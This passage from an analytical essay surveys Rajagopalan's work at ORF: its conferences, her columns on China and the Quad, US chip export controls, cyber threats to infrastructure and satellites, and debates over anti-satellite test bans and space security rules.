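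The essay also challenges Rajagopalan's own position. Her policy papers recommend that the four Quad countries cooperate on technology, and the Quad's working group on critical technologies is one of the coalitions Parsheera examines. If Parsheera is right, such groups may produce separate sets of rules that become harder to reconcile with China's. Rajagopalan could reply that securing chip supplies or sharing cyberattack warnings requires trust among the participants, whereas AI principles are meant for everyone.

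Abagail Lawson's essay applies ideas from mediation to the UN's two sets of talks on cyber security, an expert group and an open-ended working group (OEWG), both of which issued reports in 2021. She thinks critics expect too much of them. In her view, talks can be useful without settling anything, for instance by getting governments to name officials whom others can call after an attack. But those officials need expertise and staff, and a national cyber emergency team of two people cannot do much with a hotline. Lawson therefore treats help for poorer countries as a precondition for confidence-building measures. The centre's own essay on future warfare, which recommended hotlines the following year, did not mention this need.

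Lawson compares the UN's voluntary rules, such as not attacking critical infrastructure, with the rules a mediator might set for a fair fight. The UN rules are weak because cyberspace has no referee. Mediators also expect a settlement only when a conflict is "ripe", meaning that both sides find the stalemate painful or see a disaster coming, and she judges that the major powers had reached neither point. James Lewis argues in the same volume that states should start punishing those who break the rules. The two essays are more compatible than the editors suggest by placing Lawson and Lewis at different points on a spectrum. If the great powers will not settle because cyberattacks have too few consequences for them, penalties are one way to increase those consequences.

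### The Raisina Dialogue

The Raisina Dialogue is a much grander event than CyFy, and technology is only one of its subjects. ORF holds it every year with India's Ministry of External Affairs. The pandemic forced most of the 2021 meeting online, and Saran promised 50 sessions and 150 speakers from 50 countries, according to ORF's *Conference Report Raisina Dialogue 2021* (2021).

Rajagopalan appeared in three of those sessions. The agenda, Observer Research Foundation's *Raisina Dialogue 2021* (2021), lists her as the centre's director, so she held the post by mid-April 2021, six months before she welcomed guests at CyFy. She moderated a conversation on the Indo-Pacific between Admiral Karambir Singh, head of the Indian navy, and Admiral Phil Davidson, who led American forces in the region. A recording is available as Observer Research Foundation's *Samudra Manthan*. She also sat on a panel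 about feminist foreign policy with French and German officials.

The session closest to military AI was her conversation with Linden Blue, the chief executive of the drone maker General Atomics Aeronautical Systems. Blue predicted that space would be the most important military domain of the next decade, because drones depend on satellites to send back what they see. He argued that drones need good satellite links whether they process data on board or transmit it raw for others to analyse. More autonomy would therefore not remove this dependence. An enemy able to jam or destroy satellites could disable a drone fleet without shooting at it, a risk related to Rajagopalan's work on counterspace weapons.

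They then discussed who might cooperate. Blue was cautious about joint work between India and the United States. He thought Indian companies could help analyse surveillance data, but expected India to want to develop that skill itself. Rajagopalan proposed a wider group, describing the new drones as an opportunity for the Quad to work together, alone or with a few partners. Blue agreed that constant surveillance could discourage an adversary from acting, an idea known as "deterrence by detection". The region's countries had ways to share intelligence, but their lack of a common approach to using surveillance data was the obstacle. They would need compatible communications and strong encryption, and their armed forces would have to give up their preference for aircraft with pilots on board.

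Blue had a commercial interest in that last recommendation, since persuading India and its partners that they needed more unmanned surveillance would help sell drones. ORF's published summary does not report that Rajagopalan challenged him on it. His company's recorded gifts to ORF came in 2023, almost two years later, so they are not evidence that he paid to speak. A senior vice president of Lockheed Martin, another arms maker, joined the military chiefs of India, Japan and Australia on a conference panel about how democracies should respond to future conflicts.

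One summary and two listings are little evidence for judging Rajagopalan's part in Raisina. They show that ORF trusted her with senior military guests and that she used at least one session to argue for the Quad cooperation she was recommending in print. Saran curated the conference, and nothing in these sources shows that she shaped it.

### The space and cyber dialogues

Rajagopalan's role is much clearer in a smaller event, the Kalpana Chawla Annual Space Policy Dialogue, which ORF named after the Indian-born astronaut who died when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. Observer Research Foundation's undated report *Shaping the debate on India's national space policy* describes Rajagopalan as the chief convenor of one of the meetings, at which the American astronaut Sunita Williams gave the closing address. Secure World Foundation's *The 3rd Kalpana Chawla Annual Space Policy Dialogue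 in New Delhi, India* (2017) also names her as the main organiser. The foundation was the event's American partner, and she was on its advisory committee at the time, which helps to explain why Samson and Porras appear so often at ORF's events and in its publications.

Most of these meetings came before the centre existed. The fifth was in spring 2019, and the sixth, in November 2021, was the only one during her directorship. Secure World Foundation's *SWF Co-Sponsors Virtual Kalpana Chawla Dialogue* (2021) lists its subjects as India's space policy, weapons in space, space governance, women in the field, newcomers to it and "mega-constellations" (fleets of hundreds or thousands of small satellites that companies are launching). ORF has not held the dialogue since.

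There is no comparable evidence for the India-ASEAN cyber dialogue, the semi-official talks with Southeast Asian states that Ray wrote up. The 2019 CyFy agenda lists an invitation-only meeting on the first morning but doesn't name the attendees. The meeting took place before the centre was set up, and nothing connects Rajagopalan with it.

### Evidence of influence on policy

ORF makes its strongest claim of influence for the space dialogue. In *Kalpana Chawla Annual Space Policy Dialogue*, ORF credits the meetings with helping people from different fields contribute to India's space policy. This is plausible, since the dialogue brought companies and foreign experts together in New Delhi for at least six years. But ORF does not identify a rule that changed or an official who took up a proposal, and it has an interest in judging its own event favorably.

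In *Observer Research Foundation conference CyFy 2021* (2021), a message to the conference, Australian Foreign Minister Marise Payne called CyFy an important feature of India's policy landscape. She listed what Australia and India had done together on technology: an agreement between their prime ministers, a working group on cyber security, and the Quad leaders' new technology principles and plan to map semiconductor supply. She attributed these to governments and did not trace any to CyFy. The one concrete link she mentioned was an Australian government grant to ORF for a project with Sydney University, which is evidence that Canberra valued ORF's work, but not that it followed ORF's advice.

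Government officials spoke at CyFy 2022, including India's national cyber security coordinator, the head of its cyber emergency response team and a joint secretary from the National Security Council Secretariat, where Rajagopalan had once worked. They may have taken ideas from conversations there back to their offices, but such exchanges rarely leave a public record.

At Raisina, influence may run mainly in the other direction. The foreign ministry is a partner in the conference, which governments use to announce or defend positions they already hold. In 2021 the foreign ministers of India, France and Australia shared a panel and denied that their new three-way partnership was aimed at China. ORF's own report of the session was sceptical and included China among the reasons for the partnership.

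## Commentary in The Diplomat and elsewhere

Rajagopalan wrote far more for The Diplomat than for ORF's own paper series. The Diplomat lists more than 300 of her articles, on 27 pages of about a dozen each. She kept up a weekly pace, with 12 articles in the 11 weeks to early February 2022 and another 12 in the 11 weeks to mid-May 2023. ORF posted many of the columns on its website, usually within a few days, and published some in Marathi and occasionally in Hindi or Bengali.

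Most of the columns take a recent event, such as a summit, a naval exercise or a missile test, and explain what it means for India. China comes up constantly. Other regular subjects are the Quad, space, India's submarines and defence budgets, and its relations with France, Japan and Australia.

### One title on AI

The Observer Research Foundation's list of her commentaries has 225 English titles from August 2019 to April 2024. About 60 mention China by name and about 30 concern space. Only one mentions AI, and that column is about the trade in chips.

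Rajagopalan may well have discussed AI in columns whose titles don't mention it, such as one from February 2023 on iCET, an Indian-American technology initiative that covers AI among other things. ORF's list is also incomplete. Of the 12 columns she published in The Diplomat between late February and mid-May 2023, it has seven in English and an eighth only in Hindi. But the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a group of former officials and scholars to which she belongs, keeps its own list, which starts in June 2022 and includes many pieces that ORF left out. There too, the chip column is the only one with AI in its title. Military AI was evidently not one of her regular subjects as a columnist, even in the years when she was editing essays about it.

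### China, Russia and the need for the United States

Rajagopalan described her general outlook in *Raji Rajagopalan*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview from her time as director. She considers China the most important factor in India's foreign relations. She expects it to join the United States as one of two dominant powers, and it is also India's neighbor, with a territorial dispute between them unresolved since 1962. She therefore thinks India needs the United States to balance Chinese power. She says Americans still see India too much through its conflict with Pakistan and worry too much that the two will use nuclear weapons.

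Russia complicates this because India still relies on it for much of its military equipment. Rajagopalan warns that worsening relations with the West could push Russia closer to China. In November 2021 she wrote about India's purchase of Russian S-400 air defence missiles, which exposed it to sanctions under an American law known as CAATSA. Sceptics of closer alignment could reasonably ask why India should depend on a partner that might punish it for arming itself. She would presumably answer that Russia cannot help India balance China, especially if it is moving closer to Beijing.

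She also complains that Indian officials have too little contact with outside experts. In her view, efforts to make the bureaucracy less insular have not helped much, and Indian companies take little interest in foreign policy research even though international tensions affect their business. If she is right, few officials may read even good columns and policy papers written for their ministries.

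### Chip controls

Rajagopalan's longest work on the hardware behind AI is an ORF paper of April 2023, *The U.S. escalates chips war with China* (2023). The Biden administration had imposed new export controls the previous October. She relies heavily on Gregory Allen, an American analyst who describes four barriers:

1. China may not buy the most powerful AI chips.
2. Chinese firms may not use American software to design their own.
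3. Chinese factories may not buy American machines to manufacture them.
4. Chinese toolmakers may not buy American parts to build such machines.

Each barrier closes a way around the previous one. The barriers also depend on other countries, which make some of the essential machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict their exports, after about two years of talks in which both had worried about the effect on their toolmakers.

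The paper also explains why Washington stopped distinguishing between military and civilian customers. The Obama administration had barred Intel from selling high-end chips to Chinese military research centres, but the military got them through shell companies. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the armed forces access to civilian technology, made the distinction even harder to enforce.

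Rajagopalan concludes that the United States is ahead "at least for the time being" and that China will suffer in the short term. Some of her evidence is less favourable to the export controls. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC said it was producing fairly advanced 7-nanometre chips without ASML's best machines. She also quotes Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who expected higher costs to hurt Chinese chips for consumer devices but not to deter the military from using them. She does not address the possibility that, if he is right, the controls could harm Chinese phone makers more than the military they are aimed at.

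Her lesson for India is mostly about its workforce. India produces some 1.5 million engineering graduates a year, but few choose microelectronics or materials, and a chip factory also needs electricians, pipefitters and maintenance staff. Such factories need reliable power, clean water and large plots of land, which are hard to acquire in India. She approves of the government's subsidies and its new semiconductor agency but thinks it is too early to say whether they will work.

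She returned to the subject a year later in The Diplomat's *AI Chips for China Face Additional US Restrictions* (2024), after Washington had tightened the rules again in late March, this time also affecting laptops containing the restricted chips. Rajagopalan writes that the United States is unlikely to relax the controls while its rivalry with China lasts and China uses the technology to strengthen its armed forces. She quotes the American rules of October 2023, according to which advanced AI can speed up military decisions and improve planning, logistics, radar and jamming. She grants that businesses "may have a point" about the economics, but writes that political considerations will prevail.

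The column gives two examples of business complaints. Nvidia, which used to have 90 per cent of China's market for AI chips, warned that American industry would permanently lose opportunities there. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that cutting China off would force it to innovate. Rajagopalan treats both as commercial objections, but Wennink's also bears on security. If the controls push China into building a complete chip industry, Washington will eventually have nothing left to withhold that China needs. She reports some early signs of this, including Chinese guidelines to replace Intel and AMD processors in government computers.

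Globetrotter's *Does the U.S. Chip Ban on China Amount to a Declaration* (2022) went further, arguing that sanctions could at best slow China down and at worst turn the dispute into a wider economic or physical conflict. In January 2025, an analyst quoted by GZERO Media (2025) said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a good AI model does not require the most advanced chips, and that new restrictions would make American firms less competitive. DeepSeek's success is limited evidence against the chip controls, because it does not show how much better the company would have done with more and faster chips.

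The warning about escalation looks stronger. *The US-China Trade War* (Purkayastha, 2025) describes how China responded to a September 2025 American rule by restricting exports of rare earths to American industries, including defence and aerospace. Rajagopalan had urged the Quad in 2023 to prepare for such retaliation, but did not consider it as a drawback of the controls.

Her prediction has held up only in part. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip weakened to meet earlier limits, then let sales resume within months. Around May 2026 it tightened the rules on Chinese companies' purchases outside China but let existing data centres keep their chips, according to NewsX's *Why US suddenly blocked Nvidia AI chips from reaching Chinese firms worldwide*. The rivalry continued throughout, which suggests that commercial interests matter more than she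 allowed.

### Cyber threats on the ground and in orbit

Rajagopalan's *US Official Warns of China's Growing Offensive Cyber Power*, published in The Diplomat in February 2024, largely reports what witnesses said at a hearing of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Christopher Wray, the FBI director, said that Chinese hackers were positioning themselves in American infrastructure so that they could cause damage later. The United States and its partners had just identified hundreds of routers that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had taken over and used to hide its reconnaissance of power, water and transport networks.

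In the last two paragraphs, Rajagopalan makes her own argument that India is equally vulnerable and should use the hearing to learn about Chinese methods, build more backup capacity and work more closely with the United States. Her example is the October 2020 power cut in Mumbai, which delayed trains and shut down hospitals and stock exchanges for hours. She attributes it to Chinese state-backed hackers without qualification, although India's power minister said in March 2021 that human error had caused it. She did not need such a doubtful example, because the Volt Typhoon intrusions were reason enough for India to check its own networks.

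The witnesses differed on the state of American defences. General Paul Nakasone, who led US Cyber Command, called American capabilities "the best". Jen Easterly, head of the civilian cyber security agency, said that much of the technology under critical infrastructure was inherently insecure, so even strong defences and retaliation would not be enough. *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, a later article from the Council on Foreign Relations, supports Easterly's view, calling China a peer competitor in cyberspace and describing American networks as ageing and poorly defended. India may therefore learn as much from American mistakes as from American help.

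Two months later, Rajagopalan wrote about satellite security in *Enhancing Cybersecurity in Outer Space* (The Diplomat, 2024), after the European Space Agency and NASA had both published security guidance. She is particularly concerned about jamming, which drowns out a satellite's signal, and spoofing, which imitates it. Both are cheap, easy and deniable, so they attract criminals as well as states. A successful attack could disrupt disaster warnings, navigation, financial transactions and military intelligence at once.

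Rajagopalan thinks that individual countries can regulate satellite security fairly easily, but that rivalry between the major powers blocks global rules. She therefore recommends that like-minded countries work together to develop rules and technical defences. She also quotes the European agency's guidance, according to which even small groups of hackers can find weaknesses in space systems. This is another reason to put defences first, because better protection might stop such groups and a treaty between governments would not.

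### Rules for space

Rajagopalan doubts that deterrence will keep satellites safe. In her 2021 speaking notes for a webinar by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, she suggests that it may fail against less destructive forms of attack. She also argues that deterrence encourages secrecy, and that when states know little about each other's capabilities, they feel less secure and build up their own.

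In her December 2022 column for The Diplomat, *Why an ASAT Test Ban Is Important*, she supported a ban on testing anti-satellite (ASAT) missiles. She warned that countries could not take peace in space, or access to it, for granted if they continued to weaponise it. The United States had renounced destructive tests that April. Foye and Hernández (2022) reported in *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* that a committee of the UN General Assembly then called on all countries to do the same, the first time it had adopted such a resolution. The main reason for a ban is debris, which can stay in orbit for years and hit other spacecraft.

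ORF itself published an argument against a test ban. *An A-SAT test ban can wait* notes that 155 states voted for the resolution in the full General Assembly, but China and Russia voted against it and India and Pakistan abstained. It argues that India should keep testing because the country may one day face China and Pakistan together. India's test in March 2019 was at an altitude of only 300 kilometres and created about 400 pieces of debris, 95 per cent of which fell back to earth within a month. The article recommends further tests from ships and aircraft, either at low altitude or against "empty points" in space where there is nothing to destroy.

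That last suggestion weakens the article's case. The resolution concerns tests that destroy objects, so India could fire at empty points and still support it. The article's better argument is that a future American president could easily drop the American pledge. India could then resume testing too. But the same objection applies to much else that Rajagopalan recommends, since she often assumes that American policy will outlast an election. CAPSS's *A Voluntary Kinetic ASAT Test Ban is Merely Symbolic*, from an Indian air-power think tank, is also sceptical of voluntary promises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* disagrees with both, arguing that states gain little from such tests.

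Rajagopalan made her most original proposal in *A Consequence-based Approach Is Needed for Space Security*, published in The Diplomat in October 2023. The UN's open-ended working group on space threats had ended the month before without agreement. Russia, with support from China, Iran and Venezuela, wanted legally binding rules, while other states preferred to begin with norms of responsible behaviour. She considers a treaty ideal but sees no prospect of consensus on one.

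A treaty banning particular weapons also faces a practical problem, because almost any space technology can do harm. A satellite that can remove debris, for example, could also remove a rival's satellite. Japan and the European Union therefore favour rules about what states do with their equipment. Rajagopalan accepts this as a first step, but wants states to judge an act by its effects as well, whatever tool the attacker used. If one country jams a television satellite for ten minutes and another jams a missile-warning satellite, the behaviour is the same, but the second act is far more dangerous. Under her approach, the consequences would help determine how strongly the victim could respond.

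This approach would cover cyberattacks and jamming, which rules about missiles do not cover. But the damage shows how serious an attack was without identifying the attacker, and Rajagopalan concedes that evidence is much harder to find when an attack causes no physical destruction. A government might also have to reveal what its military satellites do to prove what it had lost. She hopes the approach would help states settle complaints, but does not say who would judge them.

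By then she had become more pessimistic about compromise. The summary of her July 2021 article for AsiaGlobal Online, a University of Hong Kong magazine, urged the American-led camp to meet China and Russia halfway, but in October 2023 she saw little hope of compromise in the near future. Her explanation for the difficulty stayed much the same. In *Space security*, a column for the French site Polytechnique Insights, she attributed it partly to the growing number of countries and companies in space.

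### After ORF

Her titles from late 2024, such as November's "Don't Give a Free Pass to Beijing for Its Aggressive Behaviour", suggest that her view of China did not soften after she moved to ASPI. She seems to have become more worried about the Quad. The headline of a May 2022 column was "Quad Summit Indicates Growing Strength", but another in September 2024 described a chance for its leaders to make it more than a "GINO", presumably a group in name only. Editors often write headlines, so the contrast may exaggerate the change. She had also expressed doubts in March 2023, when she observed that it was harder to build a coalition around military security than around other subjects, especially for countries like India.

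APLN's list stops in November 2024, so it does not show her views in 2025 and 2026. No title on it after May 2024 mentions AI, chips or space, although a discussion of biometric surveillance that July may have touched on AI. Her last listed piece on space, "The Transformation of India's Space Policy", is dated 14 May 2024, when she was at or near the end of her time at ORF.
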